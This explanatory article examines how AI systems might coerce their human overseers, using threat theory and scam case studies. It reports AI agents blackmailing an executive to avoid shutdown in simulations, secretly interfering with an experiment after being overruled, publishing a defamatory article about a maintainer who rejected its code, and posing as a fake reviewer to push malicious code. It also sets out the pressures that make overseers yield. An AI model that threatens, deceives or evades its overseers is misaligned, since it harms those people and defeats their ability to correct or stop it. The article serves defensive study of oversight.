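# How vulnerable human overseers are to coercion and intimidation by AI systems

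## Human overseers, coercion and how a threat works

A human overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is someone who can check what the system does and has the authority to approve, block or correct its actions, or to shut it down. Companies and governments treat overseers as a safeguard against wrong outputs, discrimination and malfunction, and research on oversight has mostly examined whether people notice such faults in time. Far less research has addressed the possibility that an overseer may notice a fault but let it pass out of fear. The AI system itself could be the source of that fear, and laboratory tests of language models have already made this possibility concrete.

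### What overseers do and what the law asks of them

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Its operator can make it pause before risky steps, such as deleting a database or sending money, until a person reads the request and approves or denies it. In a software team, the overseer is often a code reviewer, who reads a change that an AI system wrote, checks the test results and decides whether the change goes into the product. Other overseers are less directly involved in the work, such as an on-call engineer who monitors a system and decides whether to shut it down, perhaps in the middle of the night during an alarm.

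*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, divides this group in two. Some people are inside the chain of decisions, so nothing happens without them (a human "in the loop"). Others supervise from outside and step in when something goes wrong (a human "on the loop"). The taxonomy uses the term "human oversight" only for the second role. The looser everyday usage is better for studying threats, because a threat can reach either kind of person. However, a threat must make the approver or the code reviewer act to get a bad action through, while it only has to stop the engineer on call from shutting a system down to keep it running.

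The European Union has made human oversight of some AI systems a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera feed, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed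 it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These duties do not apply yet, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Article 14 does not mention coercion. The only psychological hazard it names is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. Fear depends on context at least as much as automation bias does. A stop button is of little use if the overseer is afraid to press it, and Article 14 leaves open whether the word "effectively" covers that case.

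In a well-known account, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), overseers are effective only if they have the means to change what the system does (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), are in charge of their own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adopts these conditions and examines how an attacker might break each of them. The paper, whose lead authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats oversight as a computer system with a human component that someone will try to exploit. It lists coercion as an attack on self-control, because another party now steers the overseer's actions. However, it describes how a misaligned AI agent might steal credentials and alter logs, but not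 how one might threaten anyone.

Coercion also fits slightly awkwardly under self-control. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as being able to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Their examples of losing it are severe lack of sleep, intoxication and seizures. A threatened overseer may be rested and sober and can still comply or refuse; the threat only makes refusing less attractive. Sterz and colleagues themselves distinguish options that only seem to exist from options that are real but unattractive, and refusal under threat looks like the second kind. If a threat works by attaching a bad consequence to refusal, it makes sense to ask how bad that consequence is, how the overseer estimates it, and what could make the estimate wrong.

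### Coercion, persuasion and deception

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them with harm if they refuse. Suppose an AI agent asks for access to a customer database. The agent persuades if it gives the overseer true reasons why the task needs access. It deceives if it describes the access as read-only when it is not. It coerces if it lets the overseer know that something bad will happen to them if they deny the request. Intimidation is broader and covers any behaviour that makes a person afraid to refuse, with or without an explicit threat. For example, an overseer may well be afraid if a system brings up their private affairs in the middle of an access request, even though it has made no threat.

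A complete threat has four parts:

- a demand, which is what the target must do or leave undone;
- a penalty for refusing;
- credibility, meaning whatever makes the target believe that the penalty would follow;
- a deadline.

A threat scam is a fraud that works by making the victim fear an invented or exaggerated penalty. In one familiar telephone version, the caller claims to be from the police or a tax office and threatens the victim with arrest unless they pay within an hour, but has no power to arrest anyone. The scam combines coercion with deception, since the victim pays to avoid a penalty that the caller has lied about.

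*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on international conflict, treats threats as conditional moves that serve either deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, or compellence, which makes someone act. The approver and the code reviewer face compellence, and the engineer on call faces deterrence.

Four pressures often accompany a threat, though each can also occur without one. Time pressure is a deadline set so that the target must decide before checking or thinking. Sterz and colleagues count it as an obstacle to oversight even where nobody means any harm, because an overseer with only seconds to react may not find out what is happening or may not reach the controls in time. Imposed isolation means keeping the target from consulting anyone while the threat lasts. Even someone with a large family and a busy office is isolated in this sense while a caller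 keeps them on the line and forbids them to tell anyone.

Shame is the target's fear of how others would see them, and it discourages them from reporting the threat. Perceived expertise is the target's belief that whoever makes the demand knows more or holds rightful authority. An AI system starts with an advantage here because organisations often deploy it for expertise that its overseers lack.

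### Schelling and Ellsberg on threats

The theory of threats developed in the 1950s, when American strategists were trying to understand nuclear deterrence. Its classic statement is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose fullest chapter on threats first appeared as an article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling studied force held in reserve. Two parties in a conflict nearly always share some interest, if only in avoiding mutual ruin, and a threat exploits that interest.

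Schelling was interested in threats that the person making them would prefer not to carry out. A shopkeeper who announces that he will cut his prices if a rival does is not making this kind of threat, because he would want to match the cut anyway. Overseers need a similar distinction between warnings and threats. A system that reports that a shutdown would interrupt a hospital's scheduling is giving a warning, as a good system should. The statement becomes a threat if the system would cause the interruption itself to punish the shutdown.

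*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, breaks extortion into steps. The extorter either leaves things alone or makes a threat. If threatened, the victim resists or surrenders, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and must leave the victim worse off than if the extorter had left things alone. Carrying out the threat must also be worse for the extorter than dropping it.

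The condition about carrying out the threat is the weak point. Once the target has refused, inflicting the harm gains the threatener nothing and usually leaves them worse off, so a target who sees this has a reason to refuse. The threatener can respond with what Schelling calls commitment, which means arranging matters in advance so that backing down is impossible, or worse for them than going ahead. They can stake their reputation on the threat, or hire an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Similarly, a driver who visibly cannot stop gets the right of way, because only the other driver can still avoid a crash.

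Schelling also pointed out that a threat of destruction works only if it comes with a promise, often unstated, that the penalty will not follow if the target complies. Otherwise the target has no reason to comply. But promises are hard to make binding. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would gladly release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards, but neither can find a way to guarantee the silence. He also notes that a corporation's "right" to be sued is really a power, because it lets others trust the corporation's promises. Scammers make sure nobody can find them to sue them, and nobody can sue an AI system, so their targets lack this reason to trust a promise.

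Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, describes blackmail with a small table of payoffs. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Threats are hard to believe because punishing is costly or irrational for the threatener. Ellsberg named four ways threateners overcome this: they can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational, which is easiest for people who really are. Ellsberg did not think logic could settle the outcome, because each side can only estimate the payoffs and risks.

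A threat may need very little behind it to be credible. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a reprint of a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a bank robbery in December 1958 in which an elderly woman put a glass of clear liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note saying it was acid. The teller could have reasoned that throwing acid would only earn the woman a longer prison sentence, but handed over a bagful of money. The police caught the woman at her next robbery, carrying a glass of tap water. Harford points out that the money was not the teller's own, and that even a small doubt about a robber's sanity can make a threat much more effective. Both points apply to overseers, because what an overseer gives away usually belongs to somebody else, and few people can say with confidence what would deter an AI system.

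An AI system's threat against an overseer is not empty just because carrying it out would also damage the system. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions that favour extortion, says it helps if the threatened act would hurt the target much more than the threatener. Slantchev argues against the common belief that a threat is credible only if this is true, and Schelling had already noted that a driver who threatens to smash an old car with his new one may succeed if the other driver believes him. These positions are compatible, since the difference in harm can help a threat succeed without being necessary.

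### When yielding looks like the cheaper choice

To yield is to do what the threat demands, and the yield rate is the share of threatened people who do so. The reasoning of a target who weighs costs fits into one line. Call the threatened loss L and the cost of yielding C. Let p_r be the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal, and p_c the chance that the threatener carries it out even though the target complied. A target who refuses expects to lose p_r × L. A target who yields loses C for certain and still expects to lose p_c × L. Yielding is therefore the cheaper choice when

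C < (p_r − p_c) × L

The right-hand side is the gain from yielding, which is how much compliance reduces the target's expected loss. It includes Schelling's unspoken promise through p_c, which is zero if the target fully believes the promise.

Suppose a threatened penalty would mean a loss of 100 units and yielding would mean a loss of 30. A calm target thinks the penalty has a 0.4 chance of following if they refuse and a 0.25 chance if they yield. Yielding would reduce the expected loss from the penalty by only 15, so refusing is better. A frightened target thinks the penalty has a 0.9 chance of following if they refuse and no chance if they yield. For this target, yielding would reduce the expected loss from the penalty by 90, so they yield.

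| Target | p_r | p_c | Gain from yielding | Expected loss if refusing | Expected loss if yielding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.4 | 0.25 | 15 | 40 | 55 | Refuse |
| Frightened | 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 30 | Yield |
| Knows it is a bluff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Refuse |

The demand and the penalty are the same in every row. Only the beliefs differ, and one mistaken belief can be enough to change the decision. With these figures, the target yields if the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 0.3. A target who judges the threat realistically (0.4) but trusts the promise completely (0) sees a gain of 40 and yields. Much of the advice to people under threat concerns whether the threat is real, but based on this arithmetic, whether the promise is real seems to deserve equal attention.

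Each of the four pressures distorts particular terms in the inequality. Time pressure mainly affects p_r. Checking whether a threat is genuine takes a phone call or a look at a log, and a target without time for either has to rely on the threatener's own figure. Imposed isolation distorts both probabilities because it cuts the target off from a colleague who would have doubted the threat or pointed out that blackmailers tend to come back with more demands. Isolation also hides the option of refusing and reporting the threat at once, which the inequality leaves out.

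Shame raises L because the target adds the disgrace of other people finding out to any official penalty. When the threat is exposure, that disgrace may be most of the loss. Shame can also isolate the target without any effort by the threatener, since asking a colleague for advice means telling them what the target wants to hide. Perceived expertise is the most versatile of the four. It raises p_r because the target believes the threatener is able to carry out the threat. It can lower p_c if the target assumes that a competent threatener will keep its word. It also lowers C, because approving an action feels less bad to an overseer who suspects that the system knows better.

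People under threat do not usually calculate whether to yield. Schelling conceded that a theory of rational behaviour might be a good approximation of what people do or a caricature of it, and valued it partly as a benchmark. The inequality is a useful benchmark because it distinguishes people who yield when yielding really is less harmful to them from those who yield because something has distorted their estimates, and the two groups need different help.

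### People who cannot deliver, and people who have yielded once

A threat is pointless against someone who cannot deliver what it demands. Schelling collected several examples. Banks fit time locks to their vaults. Some trucks carry signs saying the driver cannot control the alarm or the lock. Many universities do not let instructors change a grade once it is recorded, so pressuring them to do so is useless. The compulsory secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to sell the proof. Posting watchmen in random pairs guards them against threats as well as bribes. According to InvestSMART, banks in the 1950s drew the same conclusion from their robberies and installed locks and alarms that staff could not override.

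An overseer's inability to comply deters a threat only if the person or system that might make it knows about that inability beforehand. A time lock on a vault does not protect a teller from a robber who does not know about it. In AI oversight the nearest equivalents are the two-person rule, under which two people must each approve an action before it can happen, and the hold, a compulsory delay between a decision and its taking effect. A duress signal, a prearranged and inconspicuous way to tell colleagues that one is acting under threat, instead ends the overseer's isolation. Measures that remove the power to give in work better for approvals than for shutdowns. An organisation can prevent one person from approving an action alone, but it cannot prevent a frightened engineer on call from failing to shut a system down, so a colleague also needs to be able to stop it.

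Yielding once invites further demands. Schelling observed that people who make a concession move closer to the opponent's position and also lower the opponent's estimate of their firmness. The threatener can usually repeat the threat, because a secret used once can still be exposed. An overseer who approves something under duress also has a new secret, which the threatener can use in the next threat.

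All this should be counted in C, although a frightened target is unlikely to count it. If the demand in the example is made twice more with the same loss each time, the total loss from yielding is 90 instead of 30, which eliminates even the gain that the frightened target saw. Refusal can also be worth more than the single case suggests. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that outside a one-off encounter between two players, the signal to others can matter. A team with a reputation for refusing is a less promising target than one in which somebody once gave in.

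### Why threat scams are a useful comparison

Hardly anyone has measured what overseers do when an AI system threatens them. Threat scams are the nearest thing to a large natural experiment, and they involve threats too severe for an ethics board to allow in a study, such as arrest unless the victim hands over their savings. Very many people have had to make a costly decision because a voice or a message frightened them, often under all four pressures at once, and many later told the police, a bank or a survey researcher about it.

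Scams are also easier to analyze. The threat is usually a complete bluff, so the true value of p_r is zero and victims gain nothing by yielding. Those who yield do so because of a false belief. The yield rate in threat scams is therefore a fairly direct measure of how far pressure can push people's estimates, since few of those who yield have sound reasons to.

Overseers differ from scam victims in ways that could make them either more or less likely to yield. Scam victims lose their own money, whereas much of the harm from an overseer's bad approval falls on an employer, customers or strangers. That makes C feel smaller, as it did for the bank teller, though it may not for an overseer who expects to lose their job over the decision. However, most people whom scammers contact are not expecting a criminal to call, while overseers know that the system may misbehave, since that is why they have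 the job. They can also have training, written procedures and a colleague at the next desk. These advantages probably make overseers yield less often, but we need evidence to know how much less.

Oversight teams should worry most that an AI system's threat, unlike a typical scammer's, may be real. A scammer who claims to hold compromising material usually has nothing. An AI system with access to a company's email may hold real secrets about the people who oversee it, and may be able to disclose them. In that case p_r is above zero and L is a real loss. Even after calm reflection, yielding might then be the better choice for the overseer personally, while other people bear the damage. The standard advice to the public is that the threat is empty and that they should hang up, but an overseer may not be able to assume the threat is empty.

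## AI systems that have threatened or pressured people

The best-known laboratory test of AI blackmail gave language models access to a company's email, a damaging secret about the executive who was about to switch them off, and a way to reveal it. The AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own, and published the results in 2025.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

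Each model played an agent called Alex, which read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions told it to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving towards a more global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle Johnson would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook. They also revealed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten him, but the researchers ruled out gentler options through other emails, which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him.

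Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in only 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12%. Either the planned replacement or the clash of goals could lead to harmful behaviour on its own. When the researchers removed both, no model misbehaved.

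One message from a Claude model contained all four parts of a threat. The model demanded that Johnson cancel the shutdown, threatened to expose his affair to his wife and the board, and gave him until 5 p.m. to decide. The threat was credible because the model had the emails. It also offered to keep the affair confidential if Johnson complied, which is the promise Schelling thought such threats require. In an early demonstration, another Claude model made no explicit threat, but it hinted at personal consequences, asked to talk privately and pointed out that seven minutes remained. This combined intimidation with time pressure, and a private talk would also have isolated Johnson.

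The system could not send email after its shutdown, so Johnson might have escaped the penalty by cutting off its email access immediately, unless it had already arranged for the messages to go out. A frightened person is unlikely to work this out in seven minutes, which is a good reason for an oversight team to work it out beforehand.

The 96% figure comes from a scenario that researchers built to make blackmail look like the only way to succeed. Anthropic reports that models preferred ethical means when they were available, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in deployment. The artificial setting may also have affected the results. In a separate experiment, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

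These figures are now out of date. A 2026 replication tested 22 models from nine developers on the blackmail scenario and two others from the original study, in which a model could leak secrets or let the executive die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 blackmailed in 0 to 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs, leaked confidential documents in 98% and let the executive die in 100%. An explicit safety instruction reduced its blackmail rate only to 73%, and the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed in 99% of runs without such an instruction. Some of the improvement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may come from recognising the test, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its answers.

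Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they found other failures. In one simulation, a project lead overruled an AI agent's objections to an experiment and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it reasoned that people would restart the job if it resisted openly, and it admitted the interference only when the project lead asked specific questions about the run. The researchers were deliberately searching for bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Still, a system that can secretly get around an overseer doesn't need to intimidate them, so lower blackmail rates do not by themselves make oversight safe.

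No real person received a threat in any of these studies. The researchers measured how often models tried to blackmail Kyle Johnson, a fictional character. The danger to oversight depends on how likely a system is to threaten an overseer and how likely the overseer is to yield. The simulations provide evidence only about the likelihood of threats.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. This free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language has about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the software, so they act as overseers when an AI system has written the change. The matplotlib team required a human who understood the code to be involved in every contribution. The agent proposed a small speed improvement anyway, and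 Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. In a reply quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent linked to an article it had written about Shambaugh and accused him of harming the project through prejudice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the attack to 11 February.

The article was about 1,100 words long. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information. The agent attributed the rejection to his insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, including that one should fight back and that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour. The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online.

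Shambaugh did not give in. He started writing his own account the same day, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having. But the agent's article persuaded other people. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and that were attributed to Shambaugh, and had to retract its piece.

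Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, it was an odd form of coercion, because the agent had already published the article and had not offered to take it down if he accepted the code. Shambaugh therefore had little to gain by yielding. The article may influence the next maintainer more, who now knows that an agent can retaliate when its code is refused.

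It is uncertain how much a human directed the agent. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and leave it to work. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share and review code, and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight. The article attacking him appeared eight hours in. It is hard to believe that one person operated the agent by hand for that long. But Shambaugh acknowledged in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the article accounted for only one or two of the 59 hours. Someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

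The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator claims to have told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to have otherwise sent it mostly replies of five to ten words. The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. When the agent reported complaints about it, the operator told it to be more professional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the agent kept running for six days after the attack and that the operator has not explained why. The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down, but it contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for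 disabling a model's safety training.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator's story can't be verified, the only public activity logs are those on GitHub, and the operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that it would also be very easy to prompt one to do it. Shambaugh faced the same pressure either way, but the difference matters more to anyone counting cases of AI coercion, because Shambaugh's estimates leave a 25% chance that a human made the decision.

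Shambaugh considers himself a "uniquely well-prepared" target. He had worked out that the author was an AI agent, so he did not worry that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had used coding agents and knew roughly what they could do. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he posted under his own name. He had the time and skill to publish a reply quickly. He told Weiss that he was never afraid, and that people in his role develop a thick skin.

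Most overseers lack at least some of these advantages, nearly all of which either reduced the harm Shambaugh could expect or helped him judge it accurately. He believes the same attack would already work against the right person, and wonders what an AI system could have made him do if it had found something he wanted to hide. Even he could only reject the code. He could not shut the agent down, and it kept submitting changes to other projects.

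### The AI Security Institute incident

The second real case began during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

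The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes how Mythos 5 came across a real open-source project unrelated to the test and treated it as a way into the simulated network. It researched the project's maintainers and proposed a bug fix containing hidden malicious code. Another GitHub user became suspicious, tested the code safely and warned the maintainer. Mythos 5 then used a second false identity to pose as an independent reviewer who had found the code safe, and timed the comments from its two accounts to seem unrelated. It also sent five file transfers under invented names, three with messages urging the maintainer to accept and release the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers.

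When people challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In a separate run, after GitHub suspended an account that several agents were using, Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension while posing as a human.

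The agent deceived the maintainer about who was speaking and applied social pressure by making it look as though other people had already approved the code. None of this was coercion, because the agent attached no penalty to refusal. Still, anyone who refuses in that position has to go against what appears to be the judgement of their peers. The other user's warning probably helped, because it gave the maintainer a real second opinion. The false reviewer also shows that the two-person rule gives no protection if the second person might be the AI system under another name.

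The simulation came much closer to a complete threat than either of the real cases did:

| | Simulated blackmail | Attack on Shambaugh | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel the shutdown | Accept the code, by implication | Accept and release the code |
| Penalty for refusing | Exposure of an affair | Public attack, already under way | None |
| Source of credibility | Possession of the emails | The published article | False endorsements of the code |
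| Deadline | The planned shutdown | None | None reported |
| Response | No real target | Refusal | Refusal |

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions. It cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere or exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt had wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which may have led agents to try other approaches. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. They had no instruction to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had thought that models with safety training did not need one. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but had no monitoring that could block actions as they happened. When it published its account in August, it was still settling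 the scope of an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that AI systems will hack when people ask them to, and that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing approaches that nobody authorised. Mitchell's explanation fits the malicious code better than the false reviewer, because AISI had set the agents a technical problem and did not expect them to target real people.

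### Criminals who use AI to write their threats

Criminals have used AI models to make threats more efficiently. In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The model analysed stolen financial records to help set the amounts and wrote demands tailored to each victim. Anthropic did not report whether any victims paid.

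The case shows that a tailored threat no longer takes much work. An extorter used to need time to find out what each victim feared and could afford, but an AI model can now extract this from a large pile of stolen files. The criminal also held real data, so these threats, unlike those in most threat scams, were not bluffs. Since a human decided to make the threats, the case is not evidence that AI systems will coerce people of their own accord.

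### Why yielding rarely becomes public

Shambaugh and the maintainer in the AISI incident both refused, and no equally well-documented case has emerged of an overseer giving in to an AI system. This is only weak evidence that overseers are hard to frighten, because two refusals are consistent with a wide range of rates of giving in, and refusals are more likely to become public than cases where the overseer gives in.

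A refusal often leaves a trace, such as a rejected request with an argument underneath it. An approval given out of fear looks the same in the records as any other approval. The system gets what it demanded and work continues, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Inaction leaves even less of a trace. If an on-call engineer is too frightened to shut a system down, the log may show only an alarm and a decision to keep watching.

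Someone who yielded to a threat also has strong reasons to keep quiet. They may be ashamed, or fear losing their job for approving something they knew to be wrong. With blackmail, reporting the threat can mean revealing the secret they yielded to protect. Shambaugh, by contrast, had followed his project's rules and had nothing to hide, and a public account was his best defence. Even so, Weiss writes that he gave up a tremendous amount of privacy by coming forward. The maintainer in the AISI incident did not need to come forward, because a government institute detected the agent's activity and chose to publish it.

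A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose AI systems threaten 100 overseers and 30 of them yield. If one in five of those who refuse goes public, but only one in fifty of those who yield, the public will hear of an average of 14 refusals and 0.6 cases of yielding. Anyone who relied on the published cases would estimate a yield rate of about 4% instead of 30%.

The bias is probably not absolute. Many people who refuse also say nothing, because a maintainer who closes a request and ignores a bot's angry messages has little to report. Some cases of yielding will become known because of the damage they do. If the maintainer in the AISI incident had released the malicious code, its users might well have discovered it. But investigators could easily have blamed the release on a careless review, unless the maintainer told them about the pressure.

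Experiments in which a machine pressures volunteers avoid this problem because researchers see every response. People who have obeyed a fraudulent threat are also easier to find than overseers who have yielded, because their money is missing and a bank, a relative or a police officer may eventually ask where it went.

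## Case reports of people who obeyed fraudulent threats

A "digital arrest" is a scam that relies on threats. Callers pose as police officers or other officials, accuse the target of a serious crime and claim to be holding them in custody by phone or video call. Indian law has no such procedure, but Indians lost more than 1.2 billion rupees to the scam between January and April 2024, according to official figures in the BBC's *'You are under digital arrest'*. It was still common enough in September 2026 that the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal detective agency, searched 89 locations in 20 states, as Mehta reports in *Digital Arrest Scams* (2026). Some of these "arrests" last for days, so victims can describe the sequence of pressures they faced.

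### A week in "digital custody"

Ruchika Tandon, a 44-year-old neurologist at a leading hospital in Lucknow, got the first call in August 2024. The caller claimed to work for the telecoms regulator and said it was about to disconnect her number because of complaints about harassing messages. Moments later a supposed senior police officer took over. He accused her of laundering money for people who trafficked women and children, and said the police would arrest her in five minutes. Tandon was angry and kept saying that it could not be true. But the threat had already escalated from disconnection to arrest, and she had no time to ask anyone whether the accusation made sense.

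The officer then seemed to soften. He said that the CBI would take over the case, and that he would try to talk it out of jailing her if she accepted "digital custody" instead. This was the promise that Schelling thought a threat needs. Tandon had been deciding whether to believe the accusation. Now she had to choose between a cell and her own home, and choosing her home meant going along with the accusation.

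The officer called the case a matter of national secrecy. Over the next six days, three men and a woman watched Tandon through her phone's camera, even while she cooked and slept. Many people around her might have helped, and her students had reason to wonder why she woke them at night to buy more mobile data. But the scammers made her tell her hospital and her relatives, falsely, that she was too ill to work or see anyone, and they made her hide when an uncle visited. They also spoke directly to her 70-year-old mother and urged her to keep quiet for her daughter's sake.

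The scammers needed only five minutes to get Tandon into "custody". Once she could not talk freely to anyone, they no longer needed much time pressure and could take a week over the rest. This suggests that a compulsory hold does little to protect targets who have to spend it alone with the person threatening them.

After more than 700 questions and a staged trial, the scammers offered Tandon bail in exchange for her savings. She emptied half a dozen bank accounts, and she and her family lost nearly 25 million rupees (about $300,000). She believed she would get the money back after "government verification", which made C, the cost term in the inequality for yielding, look close to zero. Someone who expects a refund may pay even if they think the threat is probably empty.

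Nobody intervened to help Tandon. The scammers hung up once they had the money, and she went back to work still believing the case was real. Exhausted, she searched the internet for terms such as "digital custody" and found newspaper stories about other victims. Even then, she went to the police station hoping the officers who had questioned her were real, and wondered as she filed her complaint whether the station was fake too. Officers at another station laughed when they heard her story. Police later arrested 18 suspects, but she had got back only 1.2 million rupees when the BBC published its account.

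A check through another channel broke the scammers' hold on Tandon, but only after they had left. Nilanjan Mukhopadhyay, a journalist in Delhi, escaped in time. In July 2024 callers told him that someone had used his defunct bank account to launder money, and they watched him through his computer for 28 hours. He grew suspicious when one of them, posing as a police officer, asked why he had not cashed in his mutual funds. Suspicion alone did not free him, and he had already moved his money into one account, ready to send. But he slipped out of his study, spoke briefly to his wife and got a message to friends. They had not spent 28 hours listening to the callers, and they recognized the scam at once and told her to disconnect the modem.

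### How the stages fit together

*Digital arrest in the cyber age*, by Robert, Singh and colleagues (2026), divides the scam into initiation, manipulation and compliance. In the first stage, the callers establish their authority through formal language and official symbols before making any explicit threat. In the second, they make the penalty seem severe and likely, and the target's ability to deal with it seem small. By the third, obedience looks like the safest option. The paper is conceptual and has no victim data of its own. Tandon's ordeal lasted a week and some have lasted longer, which fits poorly with the paper's description of digital arrest as short and intense compared with slower romance scams.

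Interviews with victims suggest a similar order. For *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 71 people in Chongqing, China, who had reported a fraud to the police in early 2024. They also found three stages: the victim comes to trust the scammer, then becomes increasingly emotional, and finally loses much of their control over their actions. Many of the 71 were hoping for a reward and had received no threat, but others had been told that they were suspects in a money-laundering case or that a relative would go to jail.

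Two of their findings help explain why people do not stop complying. Victims described continuing to comply even after the story began to contradict itself. Tandon missed such a contradiction when her "judge" used the first name and photograph of India's recently retired chief justice. Scammers also tended to announce a new problem just when the victim expected the matter to be over. The victim then had to pay again or lose the money already paid, so each payment increased what they could expect to lose by refusing.

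Professional experience does not always protect people from fraudulent threats. Sharma reports in *Retired Police Officer Loses ₹19 Lakh In Digital Arrest Scam* (2026) that a 61-year-old retired police sub-inspector transferred 1.9 million rupees to callers who claimed to have found links between him and a terrorist organisation. He must have known how the police arrest people, but he realised only after paying that the callers had cheated him. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam information service, warns that people who are confident in their own judgement may be less likely to ask for anyone else's. Overseers are also experts, so they too could be less likely to seek a second opinion.

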